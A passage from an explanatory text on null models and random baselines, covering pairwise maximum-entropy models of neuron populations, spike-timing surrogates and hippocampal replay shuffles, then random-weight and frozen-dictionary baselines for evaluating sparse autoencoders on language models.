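Any three such neurons that break this rule have higher-order structure. Suppose that the four probabilities are 80%, 5%, 1% and 2%. The left side is then 0.025 and the right side 0.008. Fitting both null models to these neurons gives:

| Pattern | Data | Independent neurons | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 80% | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| One particular neuron alone | 5% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
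| One particular pair alone | 1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| All three | 2% | 0.07% | 1.7% |

All three neurons fire together 27 times as often as they would if they were independent, but only 1.2 times as often as the pairwise model predicts. The excess over the pairwise model would still be easy to detect. An hour of data contains 180,000 bins. If the bins are independent, the data would contain about 3,600 triple events, compared with the 3,060 the model predicts, a difference of ten standard deviations.

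Researchers usually report the size of such a discrepancy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model *Q* is from the true distribution *P*:

*D* = Σ *P*(*r*) × log₂(*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)), summed over all patterns.

In the example, *D* is 0.0914 bits for the independent model and 0.0024 bits for the pairwise model, so the pairwise model captures 1 − 0.0024/0.0914, or 97%, of the total correlation. Triplet structure can therefore be real and highly significant even when the pairwise model captures a very high share.

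### What pairs captured in the retina

Schneidman and colleagues fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten retinal cells. It captured about 90% of the total correlation, with only 55 parameters for 1,024 possible spike patterns. The share was similar for other films and bin widths, for guinea pig retina, and for cultured cortical neurons.

They also tried a model based on tuning alone, in which each cell follows its own changing response to the film and the cells are otherwise independent. It had about 10,000 parameters, yet captured less of the correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups. Shared responses to the film therefore did not fully explain how these cells fired together.

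Surprisingly, weak correlations between pairs of cells accounted for most of the large excess of joint firing, leaving little for higher-order structure to explain. Schneidman and colleagues also predicted that correlations would completely dominate larger networks, but this depends on whether results from ten cells extend to hundreds.

### Why a good fit may be guaranteed

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argued that ten cells are a poor guide. Their reasoning starts from the fact that spikes are rare in short bins. If a neuron fires in a given bin with probability *q*, chance coincidences between two neurons have a probability of about *q*², and those between three have a probability of about *q*³. Independent neurons miss the pair correlations, so their error grows as *N*²*q*² for *N* neurons. The pairwise model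 misses only triplets and larger groups, and its error grows as *N*³*q*³. Dividing the second error by the first gives the share of the correlation that pairs fail to capture. In the more exact version that Roudi and colleagues derive,

missing share ≈ *g* × (*N* − 2) × *q*,

where *q* is now the average over neurons and *g* depends on the pair and triplet correlations but not on *N* or *q*. When *Nq* is well below 1, the missing share is small almost regardless of how the neurons interact. It then rises in a straight line as the group grows, and this line contains no information about where the curve will go once *Nq* exceeds 1.

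For Schneidman and colleagues' groups, *Nq* was about 0.35. At that firing rate, a group would need about 29 cells to reach the crossover at *Nq* = 1. In two studies of cortex, *Nq* was between 0.06 and 0.4. For the three imaginary neurons above, it is 0.27, which helps to explain why pairs captured 97% of their correlation despite the triplet structure.

Shorter bins reduce *q* and so improve the fit, but the model treats each bin as independent of the last, which is less accurate for shorter bins because activity usually stays correlated over time. If activity stays correlated for a time *τ* and the neurons fire at an average rate *ν*, a good fit with independent bins is assured only for up to about 1/(*ντ*) neurons. With a rate of five spikes per second and a correlation time of 200 milliseconds, this limit is one neuron.

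Roudi and colleagues also offer a test for whether a dataset is in the uninformative range. When *Nq* is small, each coupling is approximately

*J*ᵢⱼ = log(observed rate of coincidences / rate expected by chance).

If the fitted couplings follow this formula, the model adds almost nothing to a list of the pairwise correlations. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013 preprint), a later study of the retina, tested this kind of approximation and reported that models built on it were easy to distinguish from the data even for groups of only 15 neurons. The retina's correlations were therefore strong enough to be interesting, but answering the main objection still required larger groups.

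### A hundred neurons in the retina

Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, recorded 160 salamander cells during 297 repeats of a 19-second film and fitted models to groups of up to 120 of them. Models fitted to 90% of the repeats predicted the other 10% equally well, so overfitting was not a problem.

With ten neurons, the pairwise model accurately predicted how many would fire at once. With 40, its predictions began to fail for the rare time bins in which many fired. With 100, its predicted probability that none would fire was off by a factor of nearly three. A model that treated the neurons as independent was off by a factor of about 20, so pairwise correlations explained a lot, but the data clearly had structure beyond what they predict.

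Adding every triplet would have required 161,700 more parameters for 100 neurons. Tkačik and colleagues instead added the distribution of *K*, the number of neurons active in the same bin. This adds one term, *V*(*K*), to the exponential and requires only about 100 more parameters. The new model roughly halved the error in predicting triplet correlations, although *K* does not identify which neurons are active.

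So the higher-order structure was real, and much of it was simple. The surrogates that Okun and colleagues used in the earlier dispute over spike patterns kept the same distribution. Whether a null should keep this distribution depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who claims that particular groups of cells form assemblies should keep it, because a signal that makes the whole population more or less active would also change the distribution.

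Barreiro and colleagues simulated circuits to find out which mechanisms can produce departures from the pairwise null. The circuit's layout had an inconsistent effect. The shape of the input mattered more, with inputs clustered around two separate levels producing larger departures than inputs with a single peak. When a shared input is far above the firing threshold, all the neurons fire, and when it is well below, only their private inputs matter. If the shared input switches between these two levels, changing how often it is high changes *p*₃/*p*₀ but not *p*₂/*p*₁, which breaks the rule for three neurons. Connections between the neurons could increase the departures three- to fivefold.

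Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, produced strong higher-order correlations just by giving model neurons a common fluctuating input. Correlations beyond those the pairwise null model predicts therefore don't show that the neurons communicate in groups.

### Larger groups in the cortex

The pairwise model did worse in the cortex. Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, analysed up to 100 neurons at a time from four cortical areas of foraging rats. The model captured nearly all the correlation in very small groups, but only around 60% in some groups of 20. The share fell to about 20% in groups of about 40 and then levelled off, with a similar decline in all four areas.

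The lowest figures may be too low. Olsen and colleagues estimated the entropy of the data from how often each pattern occurred in about 450,000 bins. Such an estimate can't exceed log₂(450,000), or 18.8 bits, but 100 independent neurons that each fire in 10% of bins would have an entropy of 47 bits. Underestimating the entropy makes the total correlation look too large, and so the captured share too small. The researchers report that limited data did not substantially affect their results, but the figures for 20 neurons are easier to trust because the entropy of 20 neurons is far below that limit.

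Their study also shows why the captured share can mislead by itself. For one group of 15 neurons, they compared models with no interactions, with pairs, and with pairs and triplets. The distances from the data are in nats:

| Bin width | Independent | Pairs | Pairs and triplets | Share captured by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.0175 | 0.0068 | 0.0063 | 61% |
| 80 ms | 0.3082 | 0.1551 | 0.1165 | 50% |

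The shares of correlation explained are similar, but with 10-millisecond bins there was little correlation to explain, and adding triplets to the pairwise model hardly improved it. With 80-millisecond bins, the pairwise model was 23 times further from the data, and adding triplets removed a quarter of its error. An analyst should therefore report the distances as well as their ratio.

Large pairwise models can also produce bad surrogates. According to *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models*, a model with rates and correlations typical of cortex predicts a second state once it includes enough neurons. In this state, up to 90% of the neurons are active for long periods, which does not happen in real recordings. The state arises because *K* active neurons contribute *K* biases to the exponent but *K*(*K* − 1)/2 couplings, so mostly positive couplings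 can outweigh the biases when enough neurons fire. With roughly 50 neurons or more, the usual sampling procedure may stay in one state and never reach the other, so the analyst may not notice that the surrogates are wrong.

### More than a thousand neurons in the hippocampus

With 1,485 neurons, there are about 1.1 million pairs, too many correlations to estimate reliably together from a recording of ordinary length. Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations*, therefore kept only 1,484 of them. They chose pairs that link all the neurons into a tree, a network without loops, because the model's entropy then has an exact formula:

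entropy = entropy of independent neurons − Σ *I*ᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs in the tree.

Here *I*ᵢⱼ is the mutual information between neurons *i* and *j*, or how much knowing the activity of one reduces uncertainty about the other. The best tree has the largest total *I*ᵢⱼ over its links. A standard algorithm finds it by repeatedly adding the neuron that shares the most information with any single neuron already in the tree.

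The data came from 39 minutes of calcium imaging in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. The best tree captured 26.2 bits, over 50 times as much as an average random tree, and reduced the entropy by 14%. It also predicted most of the distribution of *K*, including the excess of bins with around 50 or more active neurons, which were about 100 times as common as they would be if neurons were independent.

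The tree keeps only about 0.1% of the pairwise correlations, so the result shows that widespread synchrony in this recording can be explained without higher-order interactions or most of the pairwise correlations. It does not establish that the tree describes the individual patterns. Nearly all the tree's couplings are positive, while most pairs in the recording were negatively correlated, and Lynn and colleagues note that the interactions the tree omits shape the detailed activity.

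Other models match properties of the whole population. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* first tests a model that matches the mean and variance of total activity. In recordings from the retina, the hippocampus and other areas of the mouse brain, the variance was larger than the standard approximation for such a model allows. The exact solution for hippocampal neurons switched between low and high activity, but the data did not. Matching the means and variances of several readouts caused similar problems. The study then matched the full distribution of selected readouts, and reports that this model accurately described the activity of more than 1,000 hippocampal neurons.

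A null model that fixes a readout's whole distribution is demanding, but analysts can't use it to test whether the readout has two peaks or unusually long tails, because the surrogates have the same distribution.

In *A Tractable Method for Describing Complex Couplings between Neurons and Population Rate*, Gardella, Marre and Mora (2016) present a model that preserves each neuron's firing rate, the distribution of *K* and each neuron's correlation with *K*. Fitting it to 160 retinal neurons took 14 seconds. Some neurons were most likely to fire at an intermediate level of population activity, which a model with only linear correlations didn't fully explain. Gardella and colleagues point out that an earlier study preserved the same three features by shuffling spikes, and that shuffling under such constraints is equivalent to maximising entropy. Unlike the shuffle, their model can give the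 probability of a particular pattern.

### Moving spikes by a few milliseconds

These models describe which neurons fire in the same bin. They ignore the order of the bins, so they can't test claims about precise timing, such as that one neuron fires, a second follows 12 milliseconds later and a third 31 milliseconds after that. If such patterns recur more often than expected, the brain may be using the exact times of spikes.

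The difficulty is deciding how often spike patterns should recur by chance. Suppose two neurons each fire 400 spikes in 200 seconds. At constant rates, they would fire in the same millisecond 400 × 400 / 200,000 = 0.8 times on average. If instead both neurons are active only during the same 400 windows of 20 milliseconds, and each fires once per window at a random moment, they would coincide in one window out of 20 on average, or 20 times. Under a null model with constant rates, these 20 coincidences would look like overwhelming evidence of precise timing, although the neurons share only a slow change in rate.

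Jitter surrogates correct for this by moving each spike at random within a short window. This removes fine timing but roughly preserves anything slower than the window, including shared changes in rate. In the example, jittering within 20-millisecond windows gives about 20 coincidences, with a standard deviation of 4.4. An observed count of 22 would be unremarkable, but 45 would be strong evidence that timing matters on a scale finer than 20 milliseconds.

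The window can be centred on each spike or fixed in advance. Fixed windows are easier to interpret. Their null hypothesis is that, given the number of spikes in each window, every arrangement within the windows is equally likely. If that is true, the ranking argument for the p-value applies exactly. With windows centred on the spikes, the argument is only approximate, because the recording is in the middle of its surrogates.

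Both versions can change the intervals between a neuron's own spikes. A real neuron rarely fires twice within a millisecond or two, but jitter can put two of its spikes in the same bin, where they count as one. The surrogates then contain fewer spikes, and therefore fewer patterns, than the data. Stella and colleagues found that this loss could cause false positives in the search for precisely timed patterns. They preferred to shift a neuron's whole spike train by a random amount in each trial, which leaves its intervals almost intact.

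### Repeated patterns that chance could explain

Several claims about repeated patterns failed when tested against controls that matched firing rates more closely. Oram, Wiener and colleagues (1999) found large numbers of spike triplets and quadruplets with one-millisecond precision in single neurons from monkeys' visual thalamus and visual cortex. They then built a random model that preserved how each neuron's firing rate changed after the stimulus, the intervals between its spikes, and how its spike count varied from trial to trial. This model predicted the observed numbers and types of patterns, and the patterns carried no information beyond that in the spike count.

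Variation in spike count across trials can greatly change the number of patterns expected under a null model. A trial with *n* spikes contains *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triplets, so if every trial has 10 spikes, each contains 120 triplets. If half the trials have 5 spikes and half have 15, the mean is still 10, but the average number of triplets is (10 + 455)/2, or about 233. A null model with the right average rate but the wrong variability can therefore misestimate the expected number of patterns by about a factor of two.

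Baker and Lemon (2000) reached the same conclusion for patterns across neurons. They recorded from two motor areas while monkeys gripped an object between finger and thumb. Repeating patterns of three or more spikes were common, but surrogate data with the same moment-to-moment changes in firing rate and the same distribution of intervals between spikes contained about as many.

Mokeichev, Okun and colleagues (2007) tested a related claim about the voltage inside single neurons. Stretches of spontaneous activity seemed to repeat almost exactly after seconds or minutes, and other researchers had interpreted these repeats as signs that the surrounding network was replaying a sequence. Recordings from anaesthetised rats and cats contained many close repeats, but so did three kinds of random surrogates that kept the voltage's slow dynamics.

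These negative results apply to the total number of repeats, so a few meaningful patterns could still be hidden among thousands that arise by chance. A more targeted test would specify the pattern or its timing in advance, for example based on a stimulus or a behaviour.

### Sequences in the hippocampus

The hippocampus provides such a template. Its place cells each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. As a rat runs along a track, cells with successive fields fire one after another. During later rest, the same cells often fire in that order or its reverse, in a burst lasting a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many think it helps store memories.

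In 2011, Dragoi and Tonegawa reported a more surprising effect, which they called preplay. In resting mice, the firing order within bursts before the first run on a new track already matched the order in which the cells would later fire on it. This would mean the hippocampus partly draws on existing sequences to represent a new place.

To test a burst, the analyst scores how well it matches the order of the fields and compares the score with shuffled versions. The common shuffles keep different things:

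| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the cells' identities | All the spikes and the full set of place fields | Which cell has which field |
| Shift each field along the track by a random amount | All the spikes, and the shape and peak rate of each cell's own field | Where the fields lie relative to one another |
| Reorder the time bins of the burst | The cells active together in each bin | The order and smoothness of the burst |

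Reordering the time bins is the weakest control for a claim about sequences. Activity that drifts smoothly in any direction tends to score higher than the reordered data, for the same reason that smooth firing rates exceed an ordinary shuffle.

The other two shuffles keep the burst intact and test whether the fields are in the right places. Exchanging cell identities may give a quiet cell the strong field of a very active one, which changes how much each spike contributes to the score. Shifting the fields avoids this, but it spreads them evenly over the track. If the real fields cluster around a reward, the surrogates will lack that clustering, and a burst may score higher than they do for that reason.

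Neither shuffle controls for differences in excitability. If the most excitable cells tend to fire first in any burst and also happen to have fields near the start of the track, the firing order will match the order of the fields above chance, even though the burst contains no map of the track. Swapping identities only among cells with similar firing rates would be a better control.

Counting bursts as independent evidence causes another problem. Five cells can fire in 120 possible orders, so a random burst has a 2/120, or 1.7%, chance of matching the track perfectly, forwards or backwards. Among 1,000 independent bursts, about 17 would match by chance. But if the cells fire in the same order in every burst, there is a 1.7% chance that all 1,000 will match a new track. Shuffling each burst separately would make this coincidence look far less likely than it is. Swapping the cells' identities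 in the same way across all bursts gives the right probability, because the surrogates then preserve the shared order. The evidence for preplay therefore depends more on the number of cells, tracks and animals than on the number of bursts.

Silva, Feng and Foster (2015) disputed preplay. In their recordings from rats, bursts traced paths along a track only after the animals had experienced it. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016) reported that sequences in a new environment combine a group of mostly fast-firing cells, which changed little with experience, and a group of slower-firing cells, which became more selective for place and fired together more in later sleep. They described the two groups as parts of a continuous distribution. A sequence before experience could then be partly real and partly a consequence of stable differences in excitability. Dragoi's group has continued to find preplay,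 and argued in 2019 that experience strengthens sequences that already exist.

Choosing between the shuffles is difficult because nobody knows which bursts are true replays. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, using rats that ran on two new tracks. When a method detected a sequence from one track, the researchers ignored the order of the spikes and checked whether the active cells also favoured that track over the other. The two measures should agree for true replays, but only by chance for false detections. At the same nominal threshold of 0.05, different shuffles produced different rates of false positives, so counts of significant bursts are not directly comparable between studies that used different shuffles. The researchers adjusted the thresholds to equalise those rates before comparing the methods.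 The check can't settle disputes over recordings from only one track.

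## Do features extracted from language models beat random baselines?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token by a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single activation usually varies with many unrelated things in the text, much like the firing of a neuron with mixed selectivity, so researchers look for directions in activation space that have clearer meanings. They often search for tens of thousands of directions at once, without specifying in advance what any of them should mean.

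The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*), *x̂* = *c* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, summed over all dictionary elements *i*.

The first formula is the encoder, which sets how active each element is. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each element's direction *d*ᵢ by its activity *z*ᵢ and adds up the results. An element, together with its direction and pattern of activity, is called a latent. Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *c* and the directions to bring *x̂* close to *x*, while the function *f* sets most of the activities to zero. In a TopK SAE, *f* keeps only the *k* largest activities. BatchTopK applies that limit on average over many tokens, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

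Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition) and uses only a few of them for any one token. If so, the sparsest description of the activations might be the one the model itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each token had 2,304 activations, and the dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparisons.

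### Four measures and their lowest useful scores

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by four measures:

- Reconstruction is the share of the variance in *x* that *x̂* explains. Predicting the average activations every time would score 0.
- Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what activates a latent, such as "sentiment terms". Another model then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, half of the 100 test passages do, so guessing scores 0.5.
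- Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from one latent or a few. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact cleanly. If the researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still state that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

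A high score means little until we know how well a meaningless dictionary would do. Earlier interpretability methods had the same problem. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. Some methods produced much the same map after they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so those maps couldn't be explaining what the network had learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe that learns random labels nearly as well as real grammatical ones may just be good at memorising.

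### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the saliency researchers' check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

1. The ordinary trained model.
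2. A model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight. The noise had the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
3. The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
4. The model as it was before any training.
5. A control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

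The second and third versions resemble the matched surrogates in neuroscience, since they keep simple statistics of the trained weights.

The interpretability score measured how well a language model could identify whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated a latent. SAEs from randomised models scored far closer to SAEs from trained models than to the control, which scored near chance. In the largest model, results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised versions did relatively poorly, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

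The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. They also tried an SAE with four active latents instead of their standard 32, and a dictionary twice as large as the list of activations instead of 64 times as large. Its reconstruction was clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar. Because these scores change so little when the dictionary gets much worse, they are poor evidence that a dictionary is good.

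### What separated trained models from random ones

The clearest difference was in how many different tokens activate a latent. One latent from a randomised model responded to the token "Stark" regardless of its meaning, including in "Starkville", the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a latent is easy to describe and predict, so it can get a high interpretability score.

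Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*), summed over all tokens *v*,

where *p*(*v*) is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token *v* in the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show the same rise.

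Heap and colleagues found latents in the trained model that had both high entropy and a high interpretability score, which means that they responded to many different tokens and that one description still fit those tokens. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens were generally harder to explain. The combination is better evidence of meaning than high entropy alone, because the control also had high entropy.

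Another common measure replaces the activations with their reconstruction and checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This comparison is meaningless for a random model, which predicts text very badly either way. Causal editing would have the same problem, because a random model has no facts to edit.

### Where the structure in random models comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that sparse structure enters with the text and survives the random layers. Suppose that each input is a sum of a few sparse features, *x* = *Fs*, where *s* lists the features' strengths and the columns of *F* are their directions. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into

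*Wx* = (*WF*)*s*.

The random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features are still active. An SAE could therefore find them after the layer as well as before it.

The second explanation is that random layers create or amplify sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with two layers. Beforehand, sparse data was much easier for SAEs to describe with few latents than Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that even the Gaussian data had become easier to describe this way. Sets of word vectors also became easier to describe after passing through a random network. Both explanations are therefore plausible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in full-sized transformers.

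The control kept all the trained layers but removed the consistent link between each token and its vector, and its interpretability scores fell to near chance. The version with random embeddings and random layers kept that link and scored well. Consistent token vectors therefore seem to contribute more to these scores than anything the layers have learned.

For chess, by contrast, Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary language already has sparse pieces that correspond to meaning, such as rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse.

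The test shows that a high average score is not enough to infer that the model learned the feature. It doesn't show that SAEs fail on trained models, and a latent that detects "Stark" in a random model may describe that model correctly. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from other interpretability researchers, who thought the results were valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. If so, the score is a worse measure, but researchers would still need a random baseline.

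### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach. They kept the trained language model and fixed part of the SAE at random values:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and the decoder learns which directions to attach to the resulting activity.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

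The frozen decoder baseline used random directions drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real activations, the same kind of matching that ePAIRS uses for neurons. In a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, these matched directions explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for uniformly drawn directions. For the other two baselines, uniformly drawn values worked better.

Their abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The full results for BatchTopK on that layer are less uniform:

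| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The best baseline scores, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing but only 0.554 for editing, not far above the score for an edit that does nothing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 for editing and 0.659 for probing. Picking the best baseline separately for each measure makes the random dictionaries look better than any one of them is.

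The frozen encoder's probing score is 62% of the trained SAE's when both are measured from 0.5, the lowest useful score (0.138 versus 0.221). On the raw scale, it seems to reach 88%.

Interpretability and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest baseline for these two measures, and it did worst at probing with one latent. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Even the frozen encoder's latents aren't completely random, because they respond to the activations of a trained model. If the model gives related words similar activations, the tokens furthest along a random direction will sometimes share a topic.

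### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the best evidence for the claim that trained SAEs do no better than random ones, so it matters how random it is. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves a lot of room in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Let *u* be a latent's random starting direction and *w* any direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

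0.8*u* + 0.6*w*

also has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with *u* is exactly 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with *w* is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Training can therefore align a latent with a chosen feature about 29 times as well as chance would.

A sum of several latents can align with *w* more closely than a single latent does. Suppose four latents each take the form 0.8*u* + 0.6*w*, with the same *w* but unrelated starting directions *u*. Their sum has 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 units along *w*, while the random parts point in mostly different directions and add up to only 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The cosine of the sum with *w* is then 0.83. An SAE with 160 active latents allows many such combinations.

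Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it only shows that the soft-frozen dictionary will almost never contain the feature's exact direction. The dictionary could still have learned something about the feature, because a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a latent to carry a substantial part of it.

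They also tested stricter limits. The last row of the table adds the frozen decoder with evenly drawn random directions, which has no freedom at all:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest possible cosine with a direction at right angles to the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
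| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing the directions to move as far as a cosine of 0.8 raises the explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, which is 84% of the improvement from unrestricted training. The causal editing score rises from 0.562 to the level of the trained SAE. Most of the improvement on these two measures therefore happens within the limit, so the soft-frozen decoder is closer to a partly trained SAE than to a random one.

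The probing results give Korznikov and colleagues better support. Letting the decoder's directions move doesn't improve the probing score of a single latent, so that score seems to depend little on learning the directions. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started. By the end of training it explained 86%, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't require the directions to move far.

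### What the significance tests add

An appendix to the same paper tests whether fully trained SAEs score higher than the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE from three random seeds, with two architectures, on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Separating the soft-frozen baseline from the others shows where the exceptions are:

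| Measure | Better than a frozen encoder or decoder | Better than a soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |
| Probing, one latent | 19 of 24 | 2 of 6 |
| Causal editing | 20 of 24 | 0 of 6 |

If there were no real differences, about one of 24 comparisons would be significant on average at a threshold of 0.05. The comparisons aren't independent, because many share the same trained SAEs, but 19 and 20 significant results are still far too many to attribute to chance. Trained SAEs usually beat dictionaries with a truly frozen half, but they rarely beat the soft-frozen decoder except in reconstruction.

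Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 for probing, so its training evidently failed and beating it is uninformative. Editing is also a weak test outside layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above an edit that does nothing, so a baseline could match them with almost no effect.

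With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 for probing and its soft-frozen counterpart scored 0.758. This gap of 0.048 is larger than the headline gap of 0.03, but scores varied so much between seeds that a gap would have to exceed about 0.06 to be significant. The appendix gives no significance tests for interpretability, so it's unclear how much of the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 is noise.

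The evidence therefore supports the claim that dictionaries with random components can score well enough to make a high score unconvincing without a baseline for comparison. It doesn't support the broader claim that random baselines match trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

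Nobody knows which features a model uses in its real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four SAE architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered the features better.

A small example shows how reconstruction can succeed while recovery fails. Suppose that the data contain two features with directions *f*₁ and *f*₂, at right angles, and that their strengths are never negative. A dictionary contains three directions instead:

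*d*₁ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, *d*₂ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2, *d*₃ = (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/√2.

Then *f*₁ = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2 and *f*₂ = (*d*₁ + *d*₃)/√2. Any mixture of the two features needs at most two latents, so an SAE that allows two will explain 100% of the variance, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. Only pressure to use fewer latents would favour the true directions, and only if the features often occur separately. When they occur together with equal strength, *d*₁ alone describes them, while the true dictionary needs two latents.

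How often SAEs fail in this way depends on the artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues used features that switch on independently, which real features probably don't do. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and measured each true feature's cosine similarity to the closest latent. At the less sparse of two settings, TopK explained 95% of the variance with an average cosine similarity of 0.83, while JumpReLU explained 89% with an average of 0.50.

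These results fit the claim that high explained variance doesn't guarantee recovery, but explained variance can still be informative. Across the four architectures and two settings, its rank correlation with recovery is 0.98. Heap and colleagues got better recovery on simpler artificial data, which had 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at once. A standard SAE recovered these features nearly perfectly when it had enough latents and the right penalty on activity.

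Frozen versions of TopK also remained competitive on real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's better recovery was an artefact of the artificial data. But they relied on the same measures that they argue can't establish whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK might recover real features better without scoring higher on any of those measures.

### Later comparisons

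Other studies from 2026 show that the outcome depends heavily on the baseline. *VASAE* (2026) trained only the encoder and fixed the decoder's directions to the model's own token embeddings, with one latent per vocabulary token. Reconstruction was much worse than in a standard SAE of the same size, so a trained encoder can't always compensate for a fixed dictionary, even one made of meaningful directions.

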